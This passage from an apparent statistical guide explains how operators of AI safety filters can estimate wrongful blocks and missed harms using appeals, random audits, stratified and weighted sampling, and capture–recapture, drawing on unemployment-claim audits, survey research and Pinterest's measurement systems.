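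A more elaborate version uses recorded facts to guide the assumption. The analyst first uses the people who answered to predict the outcome from facts such as age and education. This prediction serves as a proxy, which the analyst can compare between those who answered and everyone else. The model then assumes that

gap in the outcome = gap in the proxy × (φ + (1 − φ)ρ) / (φρ + 1 − φ),

with both gaps in standard deviations. Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and outcome among people who answered. The analyst chooses φ, from 0 if answering depends only on the proxy to 1 if it depends only on the outcome itself. The data contain no information about φ.

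In *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, Andridge (2023) tested this on two US surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. One had about 75,000 respondents per round and the other about 250,000 a week, but fewer than 10% of the people invited to either took part. In May 2021, the surveys overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 14 and 17 percentage points, even after the usual weighting. Andridge compared her results with official vaccination records and found that the model could have revealed the direction of the bias and given useful bounds on its size. She did the analysis after the true figures were known, so it shows only what the method could have done.

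The answer can depend heavily on φ when the proxy is weak. *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (Yiadom and Andridge, 2024) analysed a US survey in which 17.7% of people had no score on a 12-point scale of anxiety and depression. Those with a score averaged about 2.75, and the correlation between proxy and score was only 0.28. The paper's figures imply that people without a score averaged 3.0 if φ is 0, 3.8 if it is 0.5 and 6.4 if it is 1.

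Yiadom and Andridge show how to rule out some of these values by working out the behaviour they imply. If φ were 1, about 75% of people with the worst possible score would have left the questions unanswered, which they consider unrealistic. This is the same check as turning a break-even ratio into appeal rates.

For a filter, the proxy could be the predicted chance that each block was wrong, based on its topic and the age of the account. The method fails if topic and account age don't capture what makes people appeal. When the predictions for appealed and unappealed blocks have the same average and spread, the model makes no correction, even if the users who appealed had better reasons that nobody recorded.

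### Adding facts from outside the appeals

Balachandar and colleagues use outside knowledge to constrain a model's estimates for unchecked cases. They model a patient's risk of disease as a combination of recorded and unrecorded facts, and let the chance of a test rise with that risk. Heckman's model is a special case of theirs. They then fix the share of the whole population that has the disease (the prevalence constraint) and assume that some recorded facts affect who gets tested only through the patient's risk (the expertise constraint).

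They applied the model to 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, about half of whom had a mammogram within ten years. Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimate of breast cancer risk first rose and then fell with age, contrary to medical evidence. The youngest women who get tested usually have a special reason, so they are at much higher risk than other women their age. Fixing the overall rate at 2% corrected the trend. Among untested women who came to a later visit, the 20% with the highest predicted risk had 2.5 times as many cancers as the 20% with the lowest. This is some evidence that the model works for untested people, though women who return for a visit may differ from those who don't.

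Disease prevalence corresponds to the wrongful share of blocks, which is what the operator wants to know. The prevalence constraint therefore can't provide the overall wrongful share, but once that share is known, the constraint can divide it between groups. Suppose an audit finds that 60% of all blocks are wrongful, and the operator assumes that paying and free users have the same selection ratio. In the earlier example, only a ratio of 5 gives a total of 60%, so the wrongful shares must be 90% and 52.5%. If the groups' ratios differ, these two shares will be wrong even though the total is right.

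*Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation* (2025) combined a biased online survey with official totals for larger areas to estimate Medicaid enrolment in each US state. The average error was 77% smaller than with the survey alone and 31% smaller than with the totals alone.

A version of the expertise constraint could help even without an audit. Users never see the filter's confidence score, so the score might affect appeals only through whether the block was wrongful. Suppose the filter makes 5,000 blocks with high confidence, which lead to 75 successful appeals and 35 failed ones, and 5,000 with low confidence, which lead to 225 and 5. If the appeal rates *a* and *b* are the same at both levels, then

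75/*a* + 35/*b* = 5,000

225/*a* + 5/*b* = 5,000.

The only solution is *a* = 5% and *b* = 1%, which gives 6,000 wrongful blocks, or 60%. The operator can find the selection ratio this way from appeals alone, but only by assuming that the score has no other connection with appealing. Users might notice low-confidence mistakes more easily and appeal them more often. If they appealed 10% of those mistakes instead of 5%, the same method would give 51%. A few decisions can also change the estimate a lot, and it would be 53% if ten low-confidence appeals had failed instead of five.

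### Checking a random sample of people who did not appeal

The most direct correction is to find out what happened in a random sample of the missing cases. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, trace the practice to Hansen and Hurwitz, who in 1946 described sending everyone an inexpensive questionnaire by post and then following up a random sample of those who didn't reply. The sample stands for all the people who didn't reply, so the combined average is

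(n₁ȳ₁ + n₀ȳ₀₁) / n,

where n₁ people replied at first with an average of ȳ₁, n₀ did not reply, and the follow-up sample's average is ȳ₀₁. The total is n. This estimate doesn't require any assumption about why people failed to reply, as long as everyone in the second sample answers.

*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes the use of this method in a study of nurses. In California, only 27% of about 100,000 nurses replied. Researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 non-respondents from California and Pennsylvania, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%. Men made up 6.0% of the original respondents in California but 10.6% of the follow-up respondents, so the combined estimate was 9.4%. The 28,000 original replies alone would have given a precise estimate, but it would have been too low.

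On other questions, the follow-up made the estimates worse. Both groups of nurses rated their hospitals almost identically, so the first sample had little bias to correct. The combined estimate relied on a few hundred people to represent most of the nurses, and its typical error was more than four times as large as the first sample's. But Smith had to do the follow-up to learn that the first sample was good enough for those questions.

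Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues tested the approach on deaths among HIV patients at a Ugandan clinic in *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* (2013). Of 5,633 patients, 806 had stopped coming. Staff tried to trace the 406 who had left contact details and found that 107 had died and 69 had moved to another clinic, but they couldn't find the other 230. Kiragga and colleagues counted each of the 176 known outcomes as about 4.6 patients. This raised the estimated three-year death rate from 7.4% to 18.5%, close to the 19.0% in another group at the same clinic that staff followed almost completely.

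The match is less conclusive than it looks. The confidence interval was wide, from 12.3% to 27.2%, and the corrected one-year estimate was too low (11.2% compared with 15.6%). The comparison group had also started treatment earlier and had more advanced disease on average. Most importantly, the 176 patients were not a random sample of those who had left, because staff could not trace people without contact details and failed to find most of the rest.

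A larger study in Zambia had the same difficulty to a lesser degree. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* reports that researchers tried to trace 2,892 of 28,111 lost patients and, for 75% of those they sought, found out whether the patient was alive. Using these results raised their estimate of the two-year death rate from 1.9% to 7.0%. At individual clinics, they succeeded for between 54% and 93% of the patients they sought, so the correction was more trustworthy at some clinics than at others.

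Unlike these researchers, operators of safety filters don't need a reply from the user. Reviewers can check an unappealed block as long as the company has kept the request and its context. Suppose they check 300 of the 9,660 unappealed blocks in the running example and find that 177, or 59%, were wrongful. Applying that share to all the unappealed blocks and adding the 300 successful appeals gives about 6,000 wrongful blocks, or 60% of all blocks, with a confidence interval from about 55% to 65%.

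The same 300 checks measure the selection ratio. If about 6,000 blocks were wrongful and 4,000 correct, people appealed 5% of the wrongful blocks and 1% of the correct ones, a ratio of 5. Allowing for chance in the follow-up sample, the ratio is between about 4 and 6. The operator can use this range to interpret later appeals, but should repeat the check whenever it changes the filter, the notice or the way people appeal. The check will still miss some wrongful blocks if reviewers need an explanation that only the user could give, such as why they asked about a poison.

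## How does a random audit measure wrongful blocks, and how many cases does it need?

Suppose reviewers audit a random 400 of the running example's 10,000 blocks and judge 240 of them wrongful. The operator can then estimate that 60% of all 10,000 blocks are wrongful, give or take about 5 percentage points.

### The steps of an audit

The operator first chooses a population and a period, such as every block one version of the filter made in May. The list to sample from should include silent blocks and those in categories that users can't appeal, because the estimate won't cover anything left off it. The operator also needs a rule for repeats. A user who rewords a refused question four times can produce five blocks, and the wrongful share may depend on whether these count as five cases or one.

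Software then draws the sample. It can pick a random starting point among the first 25 blocks and take every 25th block after that, which gives each block a 1 in 25 chance of selection. The operator records this chance because the estimate depends on it. If staff later swap an awkward case for an easier one, the recorded chances are wrong.

Reviewers shouldn't know what the filter decided or whether anyone appealed, since either fact could sway them. If their queue contains only blocks, they know the filter's decision anyway, so the operator should mix in some requests that the filter let through. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, suggest measuring how much such knowledge sways reviewers by showing earlier verdicts to one group and hiding them from another.

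The reviewers apply the policy as it stood on the day of the block. If a share p of the n checked blocks is wrongful, the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 240 wrongful blocks out of 400, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 4.8 percentage points. The interval runs from about 55% to 65%, or from 5,500 to 6,500 wrongful blocks. Because nearly all of the million requests were harmless, the false positive rate is between about 0.55% and 0.65%. The margin covers only chance variation in which cases were sampled, not mistakes by the reviewers.

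### How many cases to check

The table shows how many blocks reviewers need to check for a given margin of error.

| Margin of error | If 60% of blocks are wrongful | If 10% are wrongful |
|---|---:|---:|
| ± 5 points | 369 | 139 |
| ± 2 points | 2,305 | 865 |
| ± 1 point | 9,220 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The total number of blocks hardly matters unless the sample includes a large part of them. A sample of 400 gives a margin of 4.8 points if the filter made ten million blocks and 4.7 if it made 10,000. The difference comes from the finite-population correction, which multiplies the margin by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the total number of blocks and n is the sample size. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used this correction when checking the automated labels of 19,405 research publications against a human audit of 1,000. The correction narrowed the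 margin by less than 3%.

### The US audit of denied unemployment claims

The US Department of Labor's Denied Claims Accuracy programme has used random audits for many years to measure wrongful denials of unemployment benefits. State employees made many of these decisions, but a denied claim is like a blocked request in that most people who are refused never appeal. A denial is wrongful if the law and the facts entitled the worker to benefits.

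The department's design document, *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, describes the method. Every week, each state draws random samples of three kinds of denial:

- Monetary denials, for workers who hadn't earned enough to qualify.
- Separation denials, for workers who lost their job in a way that disqualifies them, such as quitting without good cause.
- Nonseparation denials, for workers who failed a continuing condition, such as looking for work.

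Each state checks at least 150 of each kind a year. Investigators read the agency's records and contact the worker, employers and anyone else with relevant information. These were the national results for the year to June 2023:

| Kind of denial | All denials | Denials checked | Wrongful share | Wrongful and not yet corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monetary | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.3% ± 0.8 | 9.6% |
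| Separation | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.1% ± 0.7 | 9.4% |
| Nonseparation | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.9% ± 0.7 | 10.8% |

Together, the three rates imply about 743,000 wrongful denials out of 6.1 million, or 12%. State agencies or successful appeals had corrected only about one in six of them by the time the investigators finished. *Workers Denied*, a National Employment Law Project brief (O'Rourke, 2025), puts the wrongful share between 9% and 19% over the past ten years. The programme continues, and in December 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states instructions for completing that year's cases.

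The programme also shows why an audit needs a precise definition of error. In California, 97% of the monetary denials in the 2023 results contained an error, but only 26% were wrongful. According to O'Rourke, nearly three-quarters of the errors were failures to properly check the worker's earnings over an alternative period, but the worker still didn't qualify. Similarly, a filter may cite the wrong policy when it blocks a request that another policy forbids. TSPA calls this "wrong selection" and counts it separately from false positives.

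Cheaper reviews may miss many wrongful denials. In *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project*, Woodbury and Vroman (2000) compared the full investigations with an existing desk review, which used only the information on file. About 100 separation and nonseparation denials in each of five states went through both. No matter how they adjusted its scoring, the desk review could flag at most 41% of the wrongful denials. It was especially likely to miss the ones that depended on new information from an interview.

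In a desk review, reviewers read only the blocked request. This is enough if the request's text alone determines whether the policy allows it. Otherwise, they may have to contact the user.

Contacting people doesn't always work either. In the 2023 results, investigators didn't interview the worker in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the kind of denial. They still completed about 97% of cases by using agency records, employers and other sources. The department's formulas assume the remaining 3% are missing at random.

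### Separate samples for small groups

An audit can be accurate overall but imprecise for a language or policy area with few blocks. Suppose the 10,000 blocks include 8,000 in English, 1,800 in Spanish and 200 in Swahili. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about eight Swahili blocks. If six of the eight were wrongful, the wrongful share for Swahili could plausibly be from about 41% to 93%.

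California's unemployment data have the same weakness. Only eight of the state's 128 checked nonseparation denials were about searching for work. The published wrongful share for these was 30%, but with so few cases the true share could easily be 10% or 60%.

To avoid this, the operator can draw a separate sample from each group, a method called stratified sampling. In this example, the operator checks half of the Swahili blocks and one in 40 of the English ones.

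| Language | Blocks | Checked | Found wrongful | Each case represents | Estimated wrongful blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 8,000 | 200 | 115 | 40 | 4,600 |
| Spanish | 1,800 | 100 | 70 | 18 | 1,260 |
| Swahili | 200 | 100 | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 255 | | 6,000 |

The raw share is 255 / 400, or 64%, which is too high because the sample contains too few English blocks. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, corrects for this:

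wrongful blocks = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ).

The sum runs over the checked blocks, yᵢ is again 1 for a wrongful block and 0 for a correct one, and πᵢ is now the block's chance of selection. The result is 6,000 wrongful blocks, or 60%.

The margin for Swahili is now about 6 points, partly because the operator checked half of all the Swahili blocks. The overall margin rises from 4.8 to about 5.7 points because fewer of the checks went to English.

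The unemployment programme makes the same trade between states. California's 134 checked monetary denials represented 157,362, so each counted for about 1,174, while each of Georgia's 146 counted for about 98 of the state's 14,267. Without a separate sample for each state, Georgia would have had far too few cases for its own estimate.

Stratified sampling can also make the overall estimate more precise. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends grouping comments by a classifier's score and drawing a random sample from each group. The paper proposes this for comments that a platform left up, but the method works for blocks too. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because humans still judge every sampled case.

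Suppose the filter made 5,000 blocks with high confidence, of which 30% were wrongful, and 5,000 with low confidence, of which 90% were wrongful. Checking 200 from each group gives a margin of error of 3.8 points on the overall wrongful rate. A simple random sample would need 640 cases to match it.

The gain depends on finding recorded facts that predict mistakes. Woodbury and Vroman (2001), in *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*, looked for such facts in a five-state pilot of the programme and found few. One was whether a monetary claim combined earnings from more than one state. Denials of such claims were 44 percentage points less likely to be correct than other monetary denials, after controlling for the workers' recorded characteristics.

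### Intervals for rates near zero or one

When mistakes are rare, the usual margin of error can include impossible values. In Arkansas, investigators checked 150 nonseparation denials and estimated a wrongful share of 1.85%, plus or minus 2.15 points, which gives an interval from −0.3% to 4.0%.

The Wilson interval avoids negative rates. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

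For three wrongful denials in a simple random sample of 150, close to the Arkansas rate, the formula gives a range of 0.7% to 5.7%. A weighted sample needs an adjusted formula, usually with a smaller n to account for the unequal weights.

The usual formula is even more misleading when reviewers find no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of error of zero. In New Hampshire, reviewers checked ten denials over workers' ability to work and found none wrongful. The Wilson interval for zero out of ten still reaches 28%, so these ten cases are too few to show that the state never makes this mistake.

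To show that fewer than 1% of its blocks are wrongful, an operator would have to check about 380 blocks and find no mistakes. If it found one mistake, the upper limit on the wrongful share would be about 1.5%. The same formula works for rates near 100%.

### Combining the audit with appeals

An operator that already reviews every appeal can save some work by drawing its audit sample only from the blocks that nobody appealed. It then applies the sample's rate of wrongful blocks to all unappealed blocks and adds the granted appeals, as in the earlier example with 300 checks. With 400 checks, the margin is 4.7 points, barely narrower than the 4.8 points from sampling all blocks, because users appealed only 3.4% of them. If users had appealed half, the margin would be about half as wide.

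This design gives the right answer only if appeal reviewers and auditors apply the same standard, which they didn't in the 1997–98 unemployment pilot. Workers had appealed 174 of the 1,006 separation denials in the sample, and 110 of those appeals had a decision by the time the data went to the Department of Labor. Officials had reversed 39 of those 110 denials (35%), but the investigators considered 24 of the 39 denials correct. In the running example, such a gap could change the estimate by only about 3 points, but it would matter much more on a service where many people appeal.

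The pilot also recorded who appealed, which gives a selection ratio for each kind of denial.

| | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denials checked | 901 | 1,006 | 1,004 |
| Wrongful share | 16% | 8.7% | 15% |
| Wrongful denials appealed | 0 | 23 | 13 |
| Correct denials appealed | 7 | 151 | 58 |
| Selection ratio | 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Because the counts are small, the ratio for separation denials could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.3. Still, wrongly denied workers were only a little more likely to appeal than the rest. About 13% of the appealed separation denials were wrongful, compared with 8.7% of all separation denials. Most of the gap between the 35% overturn rate and the 8.7% error rate therefore arose because officials reversed denials that the investigators thought correct.

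About 144 of the 901 monetary denials were wrongful, but nobody appealed any of them, so the appeals revealed none of these errors.

### Using appeals between audits

Between audits, the operator can estimate the wrongful share of blocks with little extra work by combining appeal results with the selection ratio from the last audit. In the running example, 400 checks of unappealed blocks put that ratio between about 4.1 and 6.1. Suppose that in the following month the filter makes another 10,000 blocks, and reviewers grant 350 appeals and reject 20. The odds that an appeal succeeds are then 350/20, or 17.5. Dividing by a selection ratio of 5 gives odds of 3.5 that a block is wrongful, or a wrongful share of 78%. The range for the ratio implies a share between 74% and 81%.

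The filter may have become worse, but an unchanged filter could produce the same counts if the selection ratio had risen to about 11.7, which a longer appeal form could cause. Checking 100 randomly chosen blocks would usually distinguish these explanations, because the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points and the shares of wrongful blocks they imply differ by 18 points.

The ratio can also change if the mix of users changes, if people find the policy harder to understand, or if the filter starts making a new kind of mistake. In the unemployment pilot, the ratio differed between kinds of denial, so a shift in the mix of denials could have changed the overall ratio even if workers behaved the same way.

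Appeals can also become more or less effective over time. In a 1986–87 pilot, the U.S. Department of Labor found that appeals and agencies' own redeterminations reversed a high proportion of wrongful denials. In the pilot eleven years later, appeals and redeterminations lowered the wrongful share only from 8.7% to 6.8% for separation denials and from 15.0% to 14.1% for nonseparation denials, though some appeals were still undecided. Some of the states and methods differed between the pilots, but an operator that relied on a decade-old ratio could be badly wrong.

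### Privacy, cost and independence

Blocked requests can contain medical details, business secrets or admissions of a crime, and users in a random audit, unlike those who appeal, haven't asked anyone to look at their case. The operator can remove names and limit who sees the text, but removing too much context can make it impossible to judge whether the block was right.

Asking users for consent would bring back the self-selection that the audit is meant to avoid. If users agreed to a review of 40% of 6,000 wrongful blocks and 20% of 4,000 correct ones, auditors could sample only from 2,400 wrongful blocks and 800 correct ones. Even a perfect random sample of those would suggest a wrongful share of 75% instead of 60%.

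Some requests may no longer exist when the audit begins, for example because a contract required the operator to delete them immediately. If the text of 1,000 out of 10,000 blocked requests is missing and 60% of the remaining blocks are wrongful, the overall wrongful share could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, before allowing for sampling error. Where its privacy commitments allow, the operator can avoid most of this loss by sampling blocks as they happen and keeping only the selected requests until reviewers finish. Outsiders can't do this for posts. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) notes that anyone who samples content after moderation can collect only what is publicly accessible then.

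Some blocked material is distressing to review, which is another reason to keep samples small. If nearly every block in a category is correct, a modest sample can show that, and the operator can check more cases in categories where the rate of wrongful blocks is less certain.

The staff time and money an audit needs depend mostly on how much reviewers have to find out. At ten minutes each, 400 chatbot blocks would take about 67 hours. Full investigations take much longer. The unemployment pilot paid for two staff members per state to handle 600 cases over about a year. In a 1991 test of the department's related audit of benefit payments, replacing in-person interviews with telephone calls cut the cost by about half. But in three of the four states tested, the telephone audits found only 60% as much overpaid money.

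A filter may change before an audit has checked enough cases to measure its error rate. An operator that spreads 400 checks over 50 weeks reviews eight blocks a week. Four weeks after an update, it has checked only 32 blocks from the new version, which gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The operator therefore needs to record which version made each block and draw extra cases after a major change.

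The team that runs the filter also has an incentive to leave out embarrassing cases or quietly replace them. In the unemployment programme, state employees investigate their own state's denials, but the U.S. Department of Labor supplies the sampling software and the random starting numbers. The department also compares the size of each state's sampling list with separately reported counts of denials, according to its *ETA Advisory File*. If the two differ too much, the published results carry a footnote warning that the list may be incomplete or include the wrong cases. Other footnotes report skipped weeks, samples that fell at least eight cases short and too many unfinished investigations. An AI company could give similar control over the draw to an outside auditor, who wouldn't need to read any conversations to check that the company had reviewed every case selected.

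## How can harm that the filter missed be counted?

Missed harms are harder to count than wrongful blocks because they are spread among far more decisions. In the running example, 60% of blocks were wrongful, so reviewers who checked 400 blocks found 240 wrongful ones. The filter missed 1,000 harms among the 990,000 requests it let through, or about one in 1,000. Reviewers who checked a random 400 of those requests would find no missed harms about two times out of three.

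### Why reports are weaker evidence than appeals

An appeal comes from the person affected by the block, who usually knows about it and wants it reversed. A report requires someone to see the harm, recognise that it breaks the rules and want the platform to act. On a social platform, a threatening post may reach its target and hundreds of bystanders, any of whom can report it.

User reports give a poor picture of the harm that a filter missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures harmful content. According to the paper, people under-report many harms, some users don't report content they were looking for, and rare harms produce too few reports to track. Across policies, the amount of violating content that users saw was only weakly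 correlated with the number of confirmed reports, so a fall in reports is weak evidence that harm has fallen.

In a private chat with an AI assistant, the person misusing it is usually the only witness and has no reason to report it. Someone whose computer is infected with malware can't tell whether an AI assistant helped write it, or which one. Users may still report answers that upset or endanger them, so reports probably capture a larger share of the harm to users than of the harm users cause other people.

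Even if the operator in the running example knew that 4,000 blocks were correct, its 20 confirmed reports would be consistent with any recall up to 99.5%. The reports could be 2% of 1,000 missed harms, which gives the true recall of 80%, or 20% of 100, which gives almost 98%. Researchers have the same problem when they estimate sexual assault at US colleges. According to *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024), many assaults with a low reporting rate are as plausible as few assaults with a high one, unless researchers make further assumptions. The researchers used national crime statistics to decide between the two. An AI company would need a similar outside estimate of how often people misuse its assistant, but that is close to what it is trying to find out.

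Estimates of missed harm can depend heavily on assumptions about how often harmed users report. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) relates a group's rate of harm to how often its harmed and unharmed members report, compared with the population average. Suppose users in one country report 1.5 times as often as average, and unharmed users there report at the average rate. If harmed users report at twice the average rate, half of that country's users were harmed, but if they report at four times the average rate, only a sixth were.

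### What plain random sampling costs

A random audit of the requests that the filter let through avoids these assumptions, but it needs a very large sample. To estimate a rate p with a margin of error of 20% of the rate itself, reviewers must check about

1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

cases. With 1,000 missed harms among 990,000 requests, that is about 95,000. The finite-population correction lowers this to about 87,000, because the sample would include nearly a tenth of all the requests. Even at one minute each, 87,000 reviews would take about 1,450 hours.

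Such an audit would typically put the number of missed harms between 800 and 1,200. If the operator also knew that 4,000 blocks were correct, it could conclude that recall was between 77% and 83%.

A small audit can find no harmful requests even when the filter has missed many. If 0.1% of the requests were harmful, reviewers would still find none in a sample of 3,000 about one time in twenty. In this example, 0.1% would be 990 missed harms, a fifth of everything the filter should have blocked.

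### Estimating recall under EU law

Wei, Zufall and Jia argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the accuracy figures platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act should be precision and recall. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified about 94% correctly.

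They argue that wrongful removals interfere with freedom of expression and that missed hate speech undermines the right to non-discrimination, so the public needs a figure for each. But EU law also protects the freedom to run a business, and they think a reporting duty would interfere with it disproportionately if estimating recall were too expensive.

Stratified sampling, which groups items by classifier score, can reduce the number of reviews needed to estimate missed harm. A small pilot sample from each group shows where more reviews would improve the estimate most. In one set of simulations, the best versions of this method needed about half as many reviews as simple random sampling.

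Wei and colleagues also tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. They could not see what the removed comments said and counted every removal as a correctly removed attack, so their recall figures are upper bounds. In r/politics, 7% of the visible comments were personal attacks and moderators had removed 0.77% of all comments, so recall was at most about 10%. In r/legaladvice it was at most 84%, but moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic, so the true recall for personal attacks could be much lower.

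On Reddit, the improved method reduced the number of reviews needed by 15% to 42%. The attacks were fairly common there, at 1.5% to 7% of visible comments. Even with this method, estimating the attack rate on r/legaladvice to within 20% of its true value would have taken about 5,000 reviews, and harm in the running example is about 15 times rarer than attacks on that subreddit.

Wei and colleagues also point out that the act doesn't specify which content to measure recall on. A platform could use everything visible or only what users reported. Using only reported content is cheaper, but it would show only how well the filter handles harm that people notice and report.

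The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out templates, which platforms have had to use since July 2025, for reporting accuracy, precision and recall separately. Platforms must report all three "for automatically removed content", but they can't calculate recall from removed content alone, because it also depends on the harm that stayed up. They must describe how they calculated their figures, but the regulation doesn't specify how to draw a sample. It also calls for a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to violating content.

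### Checking suspicious requests more often

An operator needs many fewer reviews if it checks requests with high risk scores at a higher rate and weights the results to correct for this. For example, the 20,000 requests that the filter let through with scores just below its threshold might include 900 of the 1,000 missed harms.

| Risk score | Requests let through | Chance of a check | Checked | Harms found | Each stands for | Estimated missed harms |
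|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 20,000 | 1 in 4 | 5,000 | 225 | 4 | 900 |
| Low | 970,000 | 1 in 100 | 9,700 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 990,000 | | 14,700 | 226 | | 1,000 |

The margin of error is about 220 missed harms, or 22%. A simple random sample would need about 73,000 reviews to match that margin. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring requests, where finding two harms instead of one would add 100 to the estimate.

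The audit needs the 9,700 low-scoring checks, even though they found only one harm. Without them it would estimate 900 missed harms, which is close to the true 1,000. But suppose that people learn to disguise their requests, and 600 of the 1,000 missed harms now get low scores. The full audit would find about 100 harms in the high-scoring group and six in the low-scoring group, which still gives an estimate of 1,000. An audit of high-scoring requests alone would estimate 400, down from 900, even though the filter had become easier to fool.

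As with appeals, weighting works only if every request has some chance of being selected. Leipus (2026) notes in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* that platforms tend to send only their highest-risk items to reviewers, so the rest have no chance of being selected.

A tiny chance of being checked is not much better. If the operator checked one low-scoring request in 10,000, it would check 97 in total and find no harm in about 99% of such audits. Each harmful request it did find would add 10,000 to the estimate. The estimates would be right on average, but almost all of them would be too low.

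### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to measure prevalence, which Dobi and colleagues define as the share of all views that went to violating content. Each harmful post therefore counts in proportion to how many times it was viewed.

The system gives each post a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + ε).

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The small constant ε keeps every post's weight above zero, even if its score is close to zero. New posts without a score get a stand-in, such as that day's median, so that they stay in the sample. The chance of drawing a post is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. A large language model then judges each sampled post against the policy, and the estimate is

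prevalence = Σ (Cᵢyᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ),

where the sums run over the sampled posts, Cᵢ is a post's number of views, yᵢ is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if not, and pᵢ is its chance of being drawn. Because that chance rises in proportion to views, the views cancel out. Each sampled post counts as 1 / (risk score + ε). If ε is negligible, a post with a score of 0.5 counts as 2 and one with a score of 0.01 counts as 100.

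Using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample sixfold in one policy area and about elevenfold in two others, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues report typical daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 posts, which are large enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next if errors on different days are independent.

In a simulation with invented data, using the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. But when Dobi and colleagues relied on the score too heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, a few low-scoring posts had such large weights that the interval became almost three times as wide. When the score got worse at recognising violations, the interval became up to 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

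Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much harm its users see. Prevalence also differs from the miss rate. If people sent half as many forbidden requests to the filter in the running example and it still missed 20% of them, prevalence would halve even though the filter had not improved. To calculate the miss rate, the operator also needs to know how much harm the filter correctly stopped.

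### PinSieve and the miss rate

Another Pinterest system, PinSieve, combines both kinds of information. It looks for low-quality content among items that simpler models couldn't confidently classify (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *PINSIEVE*). An AI model scores each item. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to human reviewers.

Reviewers normally see everything above the threshold, but they see passed items mainly through an audit. The system records each passed item's chance of being audited, qᵢ, and estimates the miss rate as

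miss rate = Σ (yᵢ / qᵢ over checked items that passed) / Σ (yᵢ / qᵢ over all checked items),

where yᵢ is 1 for a low-quality item and 0 for any other. An item that was certain to be reviewed has a qᵢ of 1.

For example, suppose the model passes 4,200 of 10,000 items and reviewers find 920 bad ones among the other 5,800. Auditors check one in 20 of the passed items, or 210, and find seven bad ones. Each audited item represents 20 passed items, so the model missed an estimated 140 bad items, and the estimated miss rate is 140 / (140 + 920), or 13.2%. If the operator pooled the reviewers' and auditors' labels without weighting them, it would get 7 / 927, or 0.8%. Because the audit found only seven bad items, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

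In production, PinSieve passed 41.99% of these items, compared with 20.48% for the previous system, and had a slightly lower estimated miss rate, at 13.18%. Human reviewers had fewer items to check, with no apparent increase in mistakes. Gao and colleagues cap very large weights to keep the estimate stable. This can make the miss rate look too low, because the capped weights belong to passed items that were unlikely to be audited.

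The 13.18% also covers only the uncertain items that reached PinSieve. A bad item that an earlier model confidently passed appears in neither sum. The platform could calculate an overall miss rate the same way if it also gave the items that the earlier model confidently passed a chance of being audited.

Unrepresentative labels can also make the filter itself worse. Gao and colleagues retrained models on past items chosen in several ways, then had each model pass the lower-scoring half of a later month's items. A model retrained on a random selection missed 16% of the bad items, while one retrained on the previous model's observed errors missed 72%.

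### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture might seem to offer a cheaper estimate. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Medical researchers do the same with two lists of patients. If the lists are independent,

total = cases on the first list × cases on the second list / cases on both.

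Suppose a newer classifier searches old conversations and finds 200 of the 1,000 harms the filter missed, and reviewers confirm all 200. If the classifier is as likely to find a reported harm as an unreported one, four of the 20 reported harms will be among the 200. The formula then gives 20 × 200 / 4, or 1,000.

But people and classifiers both tend to notice blatant cases. If ten of the reported harms were on both lists, the estimate would be only 400. If the two found different kinds of harm and shared only one case, it would be 4,000. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives a medical example of too much overlap. Doctors who record a diagnosis in the hospital database often also notify the other registers, so the estimated total is too low. Researchers need at least three lists to test for this problem.

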